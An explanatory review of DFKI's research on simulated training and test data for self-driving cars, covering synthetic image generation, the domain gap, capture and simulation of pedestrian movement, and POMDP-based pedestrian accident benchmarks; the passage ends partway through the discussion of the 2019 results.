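# DFKI's simulation-based validation of autonomous driving and safety-critical systems

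## The Digital Reality method for making training and test data

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a research institute with sites in Saarbrücken, Kaiserslautern, Bremen and several other German cities. It was founded in 1988 and had almost 1,400 research and support staff in January 2023, according to *Digital Reality*, a talk by Philipp Slusallek (2023). Slusallek heads DFKI's Agents and Simulated Reality (ASR) department in Saarbrücken, which builds simulated worlds for training and testing AI systems, most prominently self-driving cars. He also works on computer graphics at Saarland University, and the department's approach to driving comes from graphics, because anyone who can describe a street precisely enough to render it can produce as many pictures of it as they like. The department's wider aim, according to its page *Agents and Simulated Reality*,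 is to make AI more trustworthy, partly through control over the data that AI systems learn from.

DFKI calls the approach Digital Reality. Dahmen, Trampert and colleagues give the fullest account of it in their 2019 position paper, *Digital reality*, and credit Slusallek with the core idea. They sketch uses in factory inspection, driving, microscopy and energy grids, but report no experiment of their own in the driving section.

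### Why recorded driving is not enough

The software in a self-driving car relies on neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labeled examples. Dahmen and colleagues classify these examples by source. In-vivo data come from unstaged real situations, such as video from a car driving through a city. In-vitro data come from physical sensors under laboratory conditions, such as footage of a crash test. In-silico data, usually called synthetic data, come from a simulation with no physical sensor.

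For a critical situation, meaning one in which a collision is likely unless the car reacts correctly, in-vivo data are scarce and in-vitro data are often out of the question. Nobody can send a child in front of a moving car to get the footage. The paper puts a number on the scarcity. Cars in Germany drove 7.3 × 10¹¹ km in 2016, and the accident statistics for that year list 4,195 severe accidents with children. Cut the distance into pieces of 5 m, each a possible training example, and there are 1.46 × 10¹⁴ of them. If each accident accounts for one piece, the relevant share is

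$$\frac{4195}{1.46 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about three pieces in a hundred billion.

This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The paper describes a child running in front of a car, but many children hurt in traffic are passengers. Of the children injured in 2018, 36.7% were in a car and only 21.5% were on foot, according to *Kinderunfälle im Straßenverkehr 2018* by the federal statistics office (Statistisches Bundesamt). If pedestrians made up the same share of the severe accidents of 2016, about 900 accidents would remain and the estimate would drop to 0.6 in a hundred billion. Their share may well have been different, since pedestrians have no car around them. Two things would raise the estimate: the approach to an accident takes up more than 5 m of road, and near misses would also make useful training examples. Even if the true share were a thousand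 times higher, it would still be about three in a hundred million.

Such an unbalanced dataset is also poor for training, because a network that never recognises the rare case still scores almost perfectly on average. Engineers can partly correct for this by filtering or reweighting the data, but only if they already have some examples of the rare case, and collecting those means waiting for the accidents that the data should help to prevent.

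### From partial models to labelled images

The alternative is to compute the missing examples. *Digital Reality* (Slusallek, 2018) uses a "kid in front of the car" as its recurring example. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van while a car approaches. Turning this scenario into training data takes five steps.

The first step is to build partial models, each of which covers one aspect of the scene: the shape of the street and the van, the way paint and cloth reflect light, the weather, the child's body and the way it runs, or the car's camera. Engineers write some of these models by hand. Dahmen and colleagues call others "captured", meaning that software fits many parameters to measurements, as when a laser scan of a real van becomes a 3D mesh. If the software fits a neural network, they call the model "learned". They consider pedestrians and cyclists the hardest part to model.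 Driving simulators at the time either left pedestrians out or moved them along fixed paths with stock game animations.

A partial model in this sense has to meet a lower standard than a scientific theory. It only has to produce the right output for a narrow purpose, and it doesn't have to be interpretable. That seems fine for training but less so for testing, where someone has to argue that the model represents the child correctly. That argument is harder to make if nobody can interpret the model.

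Next, the engineer combines the partial models into a parametric scenario. It contains the street, the child and the van, and has adjustable parameters such as the child's speed, the distance between the child and the car when the child appears, the height of the sun and the colour of the child's coat. Setting every parameter produces a scene. In one scene, the child runs at 3 m/s and appears 18 m ahead in a red coat under a low sun. Another is identical except that the coat is grey.

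The fourth step is to simulate the sensor. For a camera this means rendering an image, which graphics researchers have worked on for decades. Radar is harder to simulate because its wavelength is much longer than that of light, so the simulation has to go beyond following straight rays and include wave effects such as interference and diffraction at edges. ASR has worked on this extensively, and Slusallek reports one radar computation that took the department's method 33 seconds and a commercial program 13.4 hours. Even a fast radar simulator needs data on how materials such as those in a coat or a bicycle frame reflect radar waves, and in 2019 the available pedestrian models did not include such data.

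The program can produce the labels with almost no extra work. Because it placed the child in the scene, it can output a second image in which every pixel carries the number of the object it belongs to, and derive a bounding box from that. *Deep Neural Networks for Analysis of Microscopy Images* (Trampert, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2021) cites a street-scene dataset whose images each took more than 90 minutes to label by hand. The labels still have to account for visibility, since a child who is completely behind the van is in the scene but not in the picture.

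The fifth step is to train the network on the images and labels. In Slusallek's talks, the process then returns to earlier steps, using comparison with real driving to identify which partial models need repair.

### Choosing which scenes to generate

A dozen adjustable parameters can produce billions of possible scenes, so the choice of scenes matters a lot. The simplest policy is to draw each parameter uniformly at random from its range. Dahmen and colleagues argue that this is good enough if the parameter space is "well-behaved", which requires each parameter to have lower and upper bounds that contain all the variation worth having, and a roughly constant influence on the image over its whole range.

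They define influence through a measure $N$ of how similar two images are. They render a scene, add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to one parameter $p$, render it again and compare the images. The influence of $p$ is the derivative $dN/dp$. Taken literally, this derivative would be zero for a smooth $N$, because an image is maximally similar to itself and a smooth function has zero slope at its maximum. In practice one would measure the drop in similarity over a small but finite step. Where the influence varies, they replace $p$ with $p' = f(p)$, where $f$ is a monotonic function that makes $dN/df(p)$ roughly constant. By the chain rule, $f$ has to rise steeply where the influence is large and slowly where it is small. Equal steps in $p'$ then change the image by about equal amounts.

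The paper's example is the distance between the camera and an object. The number of pixels the object covers falls with the square of the distance, so the paper concludes that distance belongs on a "quadratic scale, such as 1 cm, 2 cm, 4 cm". Those steps are geometric, not quadratic, because each one doubles the distance and cuts the pixel count to a quarter. Going from 1 to 2 cm removes three quarters of the original pixels, while going from 2 to 4 cm removes three sixteenths. For equal changes in the pixel count, the right choice would be $f(d) = 1/d^2$.

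The choice of scale determines which scenes a car trains on. If the child can appear anywhere between 5 and 80 m ahead and the program draws the distance evenly in metres, the child is within 20 m in 20% of the scenes. The share is 50% on the geometric scale and 94% on the $1/d^2$ scale. The $1/d^2$ scale satisfies the paper's condition best if $N$ counts changed pixels. But because it weights distances by their influence on the picture rather than their importance for safety, it would leave very few scenes in which the child is far away and small in the image, and normal braking could still prevent a collision.

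A second difficulty is that parameters interact. The colour of the coat has a large influence when the child is in the open and none when the child is behind the van, and remapping the colour alone cannot even out this difference. DFKI knew that the measure needed work. Two years later, in *Digital Reality*, Slusallek (2021) still listed a metric for scene similarity as a goal and wanted measures more meaningful than image comparison.

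Even sampling is only the starting point, since some classes are harder to learn than others. Pedestrians vary far more in appearance than stop signs, so they need more examples. Dahmen and colleagues propose to find the hard cases with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network mistakes each class of object for each other class. They would train the network on a balanced set, compute the table on separate validation images, and generate more examples of both classes wherever the network often mistakes one for the other. A more targeted version generates pairs of scenes that differ in only one parameter but belong to different classes. If the network keeps mistaking people on advertising posters for pedestrians, the program can render the same street twice with the same light and camera position, once with the poster and once with a real pedestrian in its place, so that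 the images differ only in what the network should learn to distinguish.

Because the program stores the parameters of every scene, it can also search for conditions where errors cluster, such as when the camera faces west late in the evening, and sample those more densely. But the search only covers situations the model can generate. If the simulated children never stumble or turn back halfway across the road, resampling won't reveal that the network can't handle a child who does.

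### The domain gap

Everything so far assumes that a network trained on rendered streets will also work on real ones. Usually it works less well, and this loss of performance is called the domain gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, treats the gap as one case of a wider problem, which is that object detectors get worse whenever the weather, surroundings, look of the objects or other conditions differ from those in training. The review groups many of the remedies into diversification, which widens the training data in the hope of covering real conditions, and alignment, which trains the network to ignore whatever distinguishes one kind of data from another. Alignment across whole images has brought only limited gains for detectors, apparently because the objects take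 up a small part of each image, as a child 60 m away would, and the background dominates.

The gap between simulation and reality matters more for testing than for training. Synthetic training data are useful if they improve the network, which can be checked on real images. For synthetic test data to be useful, the error rate in simulation has to indicate the error rate on the road. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of rendered German traffic signs, makes the same distinction. It found the gap small enough for training, but said the requirements for test data were "considerably higher" and called for much more research. Traffic signs are flat, rigid and standardised, so children are unlikely to be easier to simulate. DFKI also contributed to *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022), a synthetic pedestrian dataset for safety analysis, with co-authors from BMW, Bosch, Intel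 and other companies. Some of its scenarios deliberately vary conditions that matter for safety or make detection harder, and the abstract does not claim that the dataset is complete or unbiased.

### What DFKI has measured

For driving, the 2019 position paper relies on an earlier DFKI study, *Towards a Methodology for Training with Synthetic Data* (Poibrenski, Sprenger and Müller, 2018), which examined how synthetic images affect the training of a network that marks pedestrians pixel by pixel. The position paper cites it for the finding that a mixture including synthetic images can do considerably better than real images alone. The study describes its setting as limited and mainly contributes a method for analysing synthetic data.

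The most direct test of the Digital Reality workflow concerns microchips. Trampert and colleagues trained networks to detect cracks in chip housings from small image tiles. They had 510 real tiles, half of them with cracks, and generated 99,140 synthetic tiles using a parametric model built from measurements of real cracks. They trained one network on synthetic tiles, another on real ones, and a third on synthetic tiles first and real ones afterwards, and repeated everything 200 times. The mean error rates were as follows.

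| Training data | 64 real test tiles | All 510 real tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 25.7% | 41.4% |
| Real only | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| Synthetic, then real | 20.5% | 9.9% |

Synthetic data worked well here as a supplement to real data but poorly as a replacement. Training on the mixture cut the error on the test tiles by a quarter compared with real data alone. Synthetic data alone also appeared to beat real data in the first column, but that evidence is much weaker, because it comes from 64 tiles that the researchers picked by hand, and the real-data network had only 357 tiles to train on. The second column understates the error of the networks that trained on real tiles, since most of its 510 tiles were in their training data. The synthetic-only network didn't have this advantage, and its error there was 41.4% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

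The same paper tested adaptive sampling on a different task, tracing the boundaries between crystal grains in metal. After a first round of training, the researchers took the 100 synthetic images on which the network did worst and generated ten variations of each. Further training on these reduced the error on real images to 7.7%, compared with 8.8% for training on 1,000 new random images. The gain is modest but consistent over 50 runs, and it's encouraging that weaknesses found on synthetic images carried over to real ones. However, the test used only 12 real images, and grain boundaries vary in far fewer ways than streets do.

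Other parts of DFKI have worked on the gap in a setting closer to driving, the inside of the car. *SVIRO* (Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of rendered rear seats made by Didier Stricker's Augmented Vision group in Kaiserslautern and the company IEE. The dataset has 20,000 training and 5,000 test scenes across ten car models, with different people, child seats and backgrounds in the two sets. Networks trained to classify the seats of a BMW X5 did worse on new people and child seats in the same car, and worse still in a Hyundai Tucson or a BMW i3. Replacing half the training images with randomly textured ones helped with the new objects, but the classifiers still failed to generalise well to new cars. All of these images were synthetic, so a lack of variety can cause a large drop in performance even when no real images are involved. The paper compares the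 synthetic images with real infrared ones only by eye.

In a later study, *Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022) trained networks on synthetic images only and tested them on real images from a car interior. The networks classified each seat as holding an adult, a child, an infant or nobody. The training images showed 5,919 arrangements of people and child seats, each rendered against ten random backgrounds instead of a car interior. A standard ResNet, pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached 78.1% accuracy after further training on these images. The team's own method reached 83.7%. It compresses each image into a short code and then tries to reconstruct a different image of the same class, so the code does not need to record clothes, poses or backgrounds.

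These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers used the real test images to pick the best moment of each training run, which they acknowledge is not a valid way to select a model. They also didn't compare the results with those of a network trained on real images, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 16% error is due to the synthetic data. As a rough comparison, the same trained networks scored 93.0% on the synthetic SVIRO images, about nine points higher, though the two sets differ in more than the rendering. Unlike the child behind the van, a seat occupant is also close to the camera, roughly where one expects a person to be, and mostly sitting still.

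### The REACT project

ASR applied the method to pedestrians in the REACT project, funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. DFKI's *REACT* page describes the project as strategically important for the department. The plan followed the five steps above but put more weight on learning. Deep learning and deep reinforcement learning (training a network to act by rewarding and penalising the results of its actions) were to produce compact partial models of the real world, above all of how pedestrians behave in dangerous situations. Simulation would then supply the missing sensor data for critical situations, and vehicles would train on them. The final aim was validation, with repeated comparison against reality to correct the models. Both the department's measurements of pedestrian movement and its benchmarks of simulated accidents grew out of this project. The measurements had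 to come first because simulated pedestrians are only useful if they move realistically.

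## Measuring and simulating how pedestrians move

A driver who sees someone at the kerb has to guess whether that person is about to step out. Most of the clues are in where the person looks, how their shoulders and hips turn, and whether they slow down. German primary schools teach children to stretch out an arm before crossing, but adults rarely do it. The main DFKI work on these clues is *Capturing and Simulating Realistic Pedestrian Movements* (2025), Janis Sprenger's Saarland University dissertation, supervised by Slusallek.

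Sprenger argues that simulated pedestrians still mostly move with stock game animations, and that in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, their movement doesn't show whether they want to cross. On test tracks, a robot drags a dummy along a fixed path, and newer dummies swing their arms and legs without coordination. A car could pass tests with such figures without recognizing any cue that a pedestrian intends to cross. Programming simulated pedestrians to run at the car would produce many crashes, but a system trained only on such behavior would be badly biased. Sprenger thinks a useful simulated pedestrian needs a reason to step out, such as misjudging the car's speed.

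Traffic psychologists have measured walking speeds and accepted gaps for decades, but they have recorded very little full-body motion at the kerb. DFKI therefore ran its own studies with over 150 participants, all wearing suits with inertial sensors, which measure the orientation and acceleration of each body part. The suits work outdoors and over normal clothes, but they cannot track the wearer's position reliably over time, so each study needed a second device for position.

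### At a real street

In the first study, 20 people aged 18 to 34 performed three tasks on a campus road with a zebra crossing and a 30 km/h limit, while a HoloLens headset tracked their position. They walked along the road, crossed it, and walked along it while looking over their shoulder for a bus. The study included the bus task because it looks much like the moments before a crossing.

Sprenger compared 80 crossings with 258 glances for the bus. Before crossing, people turned their shoulders, hips and walking direction further towards the street and slowed down more, but head rotation did not differ significantly. In the recordings, the hips and shoulders also turned before the path changed, which would give a car some extra warning.

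The bus task required people to turn their heads, so the DFKI study shows only that a turned head doesn't prove an intention to cross. Head movement may still be useful for prediction, and Theisen, Bergen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have since studied it as a predictor in virtual reality. The DFKI study also didn't train a predictor to check how early crossing can be predicted from the hips.

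Real streets were also awkward to work in. Traffic varied from one trial to the next, and the researchers had to align the recordings with the street by hand. A second outdoor study, at a crossroads, stopped after a few participants when the campus emptied during the pandemic.

### Germany and Japan in virtual reality

DFKI then studied pedestrians in virtual reality. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore a wireless headset and a motion-capture suit and walked freely in a 9 × 8 m area, large enough to cross a virtual two-lane road on foot. *Motion Capturing in Large-Scale VR Environments using Consumer Hardware* (Sprenger, Hell and Klusch, 2022) presents the capture method. Sprenger, Hell and colleagues (2023) published the comparison of the two groups, which they describe as the first of its kind between Germany and Japan.

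Each person made 60 crossings: 15 alone, 15 with a zebra crossing 6.25 m away, and 30 with virtual pedestrians. The cars drove at a constant 30 km/h and stopped only at the zebra crossing.

| Measure | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed on the road (mean) | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Accepted gap between cars (mean) | 5.94 s | 6.11 s |
| Wait before crossing (median) | 10.23 s | 14.09 s |
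| Aborted attempts, whole experiment | 56 | 119 |
| Wait at the zebra crossing (mean) | 2.95 s | 4.55 s |

The Japanese participants were more cautious on every measure in the table, if walking faster counts as caution, as it does for Sprenger. They were also ten years older on average (35.7 versus 25.4), because a recruiting company found them among the general public, while most of the Germans came from a university. Age could explain some of the hesitation but probably not the difference in speed, since people tend to slow down after 20.

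The presence of a virtual pedestrian affected both groups in the same way. When the virtual pedestrian waited for a long gap in traffic, participants also accepted longer gaps (a median of 6.50 s, compared with 6.10 s when alone). A virtual pedestrian who took a risky gap had no measurable effect.

The difference in routes matters most for a car's software. Germans tended to cut the corner, drifting onto the road before they reached the zebra crossing. Sprenger describes the Japanese as split between people who walked to the zebra crossing and waited, and people who ignored it and crossed straight over. The contrast looks weaker in the cluster counts. The two "Japanese" clusters hold 401 of the 874 Japanese trials, so more than half of the Japanese crossings followed one of the three "German" patterns, compared with 82% of the German crossings. A path predictor trained in one country would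 still encounter a different mix of routes in the other. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to study how well prediction models transfer.

### Children

The standard example in DFKI's work is a child running out from behind a van, so the smallest of the studies is in some ways the most relevant. Twelve children aged 5 to 13 came to the laboratory with their parents and tried up to 21 virtual crossings each, some from between parked cars. Four of the five preschoolers gave up early, two before they had really started. Sprenger concludes that the method works for schoolchildren but not for younger children.

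The schoolchildren were mostly careful. They used the zebra crossing in 48 of 52 trials and never cut the corner. On roads without a crossing or traffic light, they stepped out when the next car was 7.67 s away on average. But they made 21 false starts, stopped on the road 21 times to let traffic pass, and had eight collisions, four of them by one child. At the parked cars, some leaned out to look and others tried to peer through the windows.

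Sprenger ran no significance tests because there were so few children. The comparison with adults is also weak because the adults had different tasks. Children who know they are in a road-crossing experiment, with their parents in the building, are also likely to behave more carefully than usual. A child chasing a ball is unlikely to be so careful, and Sprenger lists that case for future study.

### Generating movement from recordings

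A recording can only replay what one person did. A neural network can make a simulated pedestrian walk anywhere by repeatedly using the current pose and the desired direction to predict the pose a sixtieth of a second later. A simple network does this badly because the legs pass each other halfway through a step, when the pose alone doesn't determine which foot is moving forward. The network then averages the two possibilities, and the walk falters.

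Phase-functioned neural networks, which Sprenger took over from earlier animation research, solve this by changing the network during the step. The network itself is ordinary:

$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{ELU}(W_1\,\mathrm{ELU}(W_0x+b_0)+b_1)+b_2.$$

Here $x$ describes the current pose and path, $y$ is the next pose, and ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. The weights $W$ and $b$ depend on the phase, a number that tracks progress from one left footfall to the next. The model computes these weights by blending four stored sets, called experts, along a smooth curve. In later mixture-of-experts models, a second network computes the blend.

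**Male and female gait.** Sprenger recorded 112 minutes of movement from 12 men and 12 women, trained one network on everyone's data, then fine-tuned a copy for each person. The differences between the copies contain each person's style. Sprenger compressed these differences and used linear regression to find the direction that separates men from women. Moving along this direction makes the gait more masculine or more feminine.

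Twenty-one people then watched seven-second clips of walking and running figures, drawn only as points of light, and judged whether each was male or female. All figures had the same proportions, so the raters could judge only by movement. They were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at most 55.7% when the network was simply given the gender as an extra input, and at most 61.9% when an all-male network was blended with an all-female one. Some clips exaggerated the style to double its normal strength, which probably helped. The raters judged only gender, although Sprenger presents the experiment as a test of naturalness. Nobody rated whether a generated pedestrian seemed about to cross, and the other motion models had no human raters.

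**Variation.** Given the same commands, these networks produce the same steps every time, so a crowd looks robotic and a car's software may overfit to one walk. Sprenger made each layer output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ and then draw its value as

$$v=\mu+\varepsilon\sigma,$$

with $\varepsilon$ a random number from a normal distribution. Drawing a new $\varepsilon$ for every frame mostly cancels out at 60 frames per second. Drawing one per step doubled the variation without more stumbling or sliding. Real walkers still varied about twice as much, though part of that came from not walking perfectly straight.

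People usually look where they are going, and a network trained on such data can hardly make a simulated pedestrian look elsewhere. Gaze control worked well only after an actor recorded new data, looking away from the walking direction half of the time. The actor's phone rang during the session, and the call stayed in the training data. Afterwards, a simulated pedestrian who looked down and then straight ahead would raise a hand to the ear, as if answering a phone.

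Foot control improved on stairs, where the ankle stayed about 5 cm above the step, roughly its true height, compared with 5 to 25 cm for the older network. But the model couldn't place a foot on a chosen spot. Hand control, tested on boxing as a faster version of pressing a traffic-light button, was too inaccurate for many uses. Sprenger called the overall performance insufficient for publication and changed approach.

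**Avoiding other people.** The replacement uses two networks. One learns from 10.6 minutes of a single actor's movement to turn a 32-number code into the next pose. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the code. It is rewarded for following its path and penalised for coming too close to others, and another penalty encourages it to turn the pedestrian's shoulders when passing. In tests with two to four pedestrians walking towards each other, there were 162 collisions, compared with 4,012 when the pedestrians could not perceive each other. The pedestrians sometimes missed their goal and circled it before arriving.

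### From a decision to a picture in CARLA

Sprenger rendered a sequence in a driving simulator in which a pedestrian waits at a red light and then decides to cross anyway. A separate agent program makes this decision and reads the positions and speeds of the cars directly from the simulation. It turns the intention into a series of behaviours: wait, look left, look right, walk. Each behaviour becomes a command for gaze, direction and speed, and the motion network converts the commands into poses.

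Those poses belong to one skeleton, but simulating a varied crowd requires many. The software therefore translates each pose into an intermediate skeleton and then into the visible character's skeleton. The two translations are exact inverses, so repeated transfers don't make the body jitter or drift. MOSIM, an open-source framework first developed for simulating factory workers, connects the motion models to the engine that draws the scene. In CARLA, the skeleton moves the character's skin and clothes, and the simulated camera records the result. DFKI tried this with the car supplier ZF Friedrichshafen, transferring animations into CARLA in 2021 and adding neural motion models and a pedestrian agent from the company CogniBit in 2022.

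A weakness early in this chain carries through to the final image. If the agent decides at the wrong moment, good hip rotation only makes the wrong decision look convincing. Bergen, Temme and Fischer (2025), in *Evaluating Virtual Locomotion Techniques for Pedestrian Simulation*, say that existing behaviour models often fail to capture the complexity of human decisions. Body size causes problems at the end of the chain. Applying an adult's walk to a child's skeleton makes the feet slide, and correcting the slide still doesn't make the figure move like a child.

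### Does a headset change how people cross?

Most of DFKI's crossing data come from people who were in no danger of being hit by a car. Sprenger assumes that they behaved much as they would at a real kerb, but says that this needs testing. The assumption has some support. Sprenger cites Oxley and colleagues, who found that people accept shorter gaps in experiments than on real roads, but that the difference shrinks as the response gets closer to actually crossing. DFKI's participants walked the whole way across, and said afterwards that they use real zebra crossings in the same way.

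The accepted gaps also seem to match field studies in Germany, which report that people need 5 to 6 s. The German participants wearing the headset averaged 5.94 s, but I don't think this agreement is strong evidence.

Gaps on the experiment's virtual road were spread evenly between 2.5 and 8.5 s, so someone who took every gap above 3.4 s would also have averaged about 5.9 s. The upper limit matters even more for the Japanese group, because Japanese pedestrians in a field study that Sprenger cites wanted gaps of about 16 s. Twenty-three Japanese participants failed to complete crossings within the 60 s limit, compared with one German, and some of them may have been waiting for a gap longer than 8.5 s. The true difference between the countries could therefore be much larger than 0.17 s.

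Other evidence points to specific distortions:

- People tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality, which Sprenger lists among the factors that could make their behaviour differ from that on a real road.
- The headset in the German-Japanese study showed 98° of the roughly 180° that people normally see. This could change how far they turn their heads, one of the cues that the recordings should capture.
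- Repeated crossings can impair motivation, and scripted scenes usually lack everyday distractions, as Schneider, Ratter and Bengler point out. DFKI asked for 60 crossings per person.
- During the warm-up, every participant in the German-Japanese study walked into a virtual car on purpose. Sprenger reports that people then relaxed and seemed more immersed, but they had also just learned that being hit doesn't hurt.

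Field studies on real streets also have limits. Qi and Menozzi (2023) note in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* that in most field studies with automated cars, safety rules kept people from physically crossing, so they signalled their decision with gestures. Sprenger proposes a direct test in which the same people cross both a virtual road and a matching practice area with instructed drivers. Until someone runs it, the recordings are better evidence for how groups and situations differ than for how large a gap a person needs on a real road.

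### The last seconds before a crash

The dissertation is about the time just before a collision, but it has the least data on that time. DFKI recorded the full-body motion of all 120 adults in the virtual-reality study, but the published results mainly cover their speeds, gaps and routes. Sprenger leaves detailed analysis and modelling of the body movements to future work. The gait models were trained on recordings of people walking around an open area or on a public animation library, and only the gaze experiments used part of the crossing data. The simulated pedestrians can therefore walk and look around plausibly, but the models haven't been trained on how people move when a car is about to reach them.

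The existing recordings could fill some of this gap. They include 175 aborted crossings by adults and the children's false starts and stops on the road, and a car needs to recognise such hesitation. They contain much less about how people jump back or brace themselves. Sprenger suggests provoking these reactions by making virtual cars appear outside the participant's view. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Weng, Mukoya and colleagues, 2023) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system with a similar aim, which records paths and poses in situations such as jaywalking and near-collisions.

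A test engineer may also want the pedestrian to meet the first quarter of the car's front at an exact moment. The reinforcement-learning controller steers frame by frame and can't guarantee when the pedestrian arrives, or that the pedestrian arrives at all. Sprenger suggests diffusion models, which generate a whole movement at once and could take the endpoint into account from the start. DFKI's accident benchmarks use pedestrians who move in a straight line at a fixed speed, which makes them far easier to time.

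## Testing driving software on simulated pedestrian accidents

Matthias Klusch's group at DFKI in Saarbrücken built these benchmarks to compare methods for deciding when a car should brake, swerve or drive on. The group started from an earlier analysis that had identified the most common types among several thousand pedestrian accidents in the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), a database of investigated road accidents. In *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Pusse and Klusch turned nine of these types into the first benchmark, OpenDS-CTS, as part of the REACT project.

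### From accident types to test scenes

In all nine scenarios, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. In five, the pedestrian is in plain view and comes from the left or the right. In three, a parked vehicle or an obstacle on the pavement hides the pedestrian at first. In the last, the car turns left at an intersection and the pedestrian crosses the street the car is entering. Each run covers about 100 m of a virtual Saarbrücken in the open-source simulator OpenDS. The car starts from a standstill and can reach 50 km/h.

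Scenes within a scenario differ mainly in the pedestrian's speed and how far from the car the pedestrian crosses. Training scenes use speeds of 0.6 to 2 m/s and distances of 0.1 to 40 m, which gives 1,200 combinations per scenario. Test scenes use 0.25 to 2.85 m/s and 4.25 to 49.75 m, in steps that fall between the training values. About 60% of the test combinations lie outside the training range in speed, distance or both, so a method that only memorises its training scenes should do badly. In some tests the pedestrian also zigzags along the pavement, which never happens in training. The benchmark has about 38,000 scenes in total.

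The group later moved to CARLA. *HyLEAR* (Gupta and Klusch, 2023) added three scenarios with an oncoming car to make CARLA-CTS, which has twelve scenarios and about 30,000 scenes. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2026) used CARLA-CTS2, which has nine scenarios and about 23,000 scenes, with a quarter of the scenes for training, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. Both studies give every scenario equal weight in the average, however common that type of accident is on real roads.

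### One scene as a decision problem

Suppose a car approaches a parked car with a pedestrian behind it. The group models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The state contains the position, speed and direction of the car and the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's goal. An observation contains the car's own state and the exact position of every pedestrian within 50 m who isn't hidden by an obstacle. While the pedestrian is behind the parked car, the observation doesn't include them. Once they appear, it includes their position but not their goal, which could be to cross the road or just to walk along the pavement.

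The software keeps track of what it can't observe with a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ there. Each step the pedestrian takes towards the road makes crossing more probable.

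An action consists of a steering angle and a change in speed of +5, 0 or −5 km/h. In most of the systems below, a separate path planner sets the steering, so the main decision is about speed. The reward is +1000 for reaching the goal, −1000 for a hit and −500 for a near miss, which means that a pedestrian is within 1.5 m of the front of the moving car or 0.5 m of its sides or back. Small penalties discourage needless steering, speed changes and delay. Each reward $r_t$ counts less the later it comes, so the total is $\sum_t 0.98^t r_t$.

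These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that driving on gets the car to its goal in 40 steps, while slowing down takes 50 but is certain to be safe. If the car drives on, it hits the pedestrian at step 10 with probability $p$, which ends the run. Ignoring the small penalties, driving on has the higher expected reward if

$$(1-p)\cdot 1000\cdot 0.98^{40} - p\cdot 1000\cdot 0.98^{10} > 1000\cdot 0.98^{50},$$

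which is true for any $p$ below about 6%. A car that maximised this reward would accept a 6% chance of hitting someone in order to arrive ten steps earlier. That may be fine for comparing methods in a simulator, but a real car would need a much higher penalty for a hit.

### Planning, learning and HyLEAP

A planner solves the problem while driving. The group uses IS-DESPOT, which samples possible futures from the current belief and arranges them in a tree that branches with each action the car could take and each observation that could follow. It samples rare events such as crashes more often than they occur, since ordinary sampling would miss many of them. It can handle new situations, provided its model of pedestrians is right. But searching the tree takes time, and the planner repeats its mistakes because it doesn't learn from them.

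Deep reinforcement learning trains a driving policy in advance. The 2019 learner, NavA3C, trained on a million simulated drives over three days. Its neural network takes in a small map image with the car's route, the car's speed, its last action and the last reward, and outputs a decision in about 0.01 s, compared with 0.27 s for the planner. However, it can behave poorly in situations unlike those in training.

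HyLEAP puts the network inside the planner. Whenever the tree gains a new node, the planner needs an upper bound on the reward still obtainable from there, because this bound determines which branches it explores next. IS-DESPOT normally computes the bound with a fixed rule. HyLEAP uses the network's estimate $V$ instead, and the planner still chooses the speed. After each training drive, the network adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce

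$$L=(R-V)^2-\pi_{\text{plan}}\cdot\log \pi_{\text{net}}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the estimate towards the reward $R$ that the car received. The second moves the network's action probabilities $\pi_{\text{net}}$ towards those of the planner, and the third keeps the weights small. Pusse and Klusch found that the learned estimates were usually tighter than the fixed rule's, which makes the search more efficient. However, a learned estimate can be too low, and the planner may then neglect a good branch.

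### The 2019 results

| Method | Safest in | Crashes | Mean impact speed | Near misses | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyLEAP | 5 scenarios | 3.01% | 14.27 km/h | 8.19% | 13.23 s |
| Planner (IS-DESPOT) | 3 scenarios | 2.95% | 16.44 km/h | 6.22% | 13.66 s |
| Learner (NavA3C) | 1 scenario | 3.88% | 19.18 km/h | 8.27% | 13.56 s |
| Reactive controller | none | 3.29% | 5.35 km/h | 6.86% | 15.17 s |

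HyLEAP was the safest method in five of the nine scenarios, but its average crash rate was no better than the planner's, and it had more near misses. A different method did best in each of the three scenarios with a hidden pedestrian. The learner did best when the pedestrian came from the left behind a parked vehicle, because it had learned to swerve. The planner did best when an obstacle on the pavement hid the pedestrian, and HyLEAP did best when the pedestrian was behind a parked vehicle on the right.

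The last row of the table is the most awkward for the hybrid approach. The reactive controller neither learns nor plans ahead, yet it crashed less often than the learner and hit pedestrians at by far the lowest speed. A formula for injury risk shows how much this could matter. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, a newer pedestrian benchmark, estimate the probability of a serious injury from the impact speed $v$ in m/s as

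$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(3.164-0.288v)}.$$

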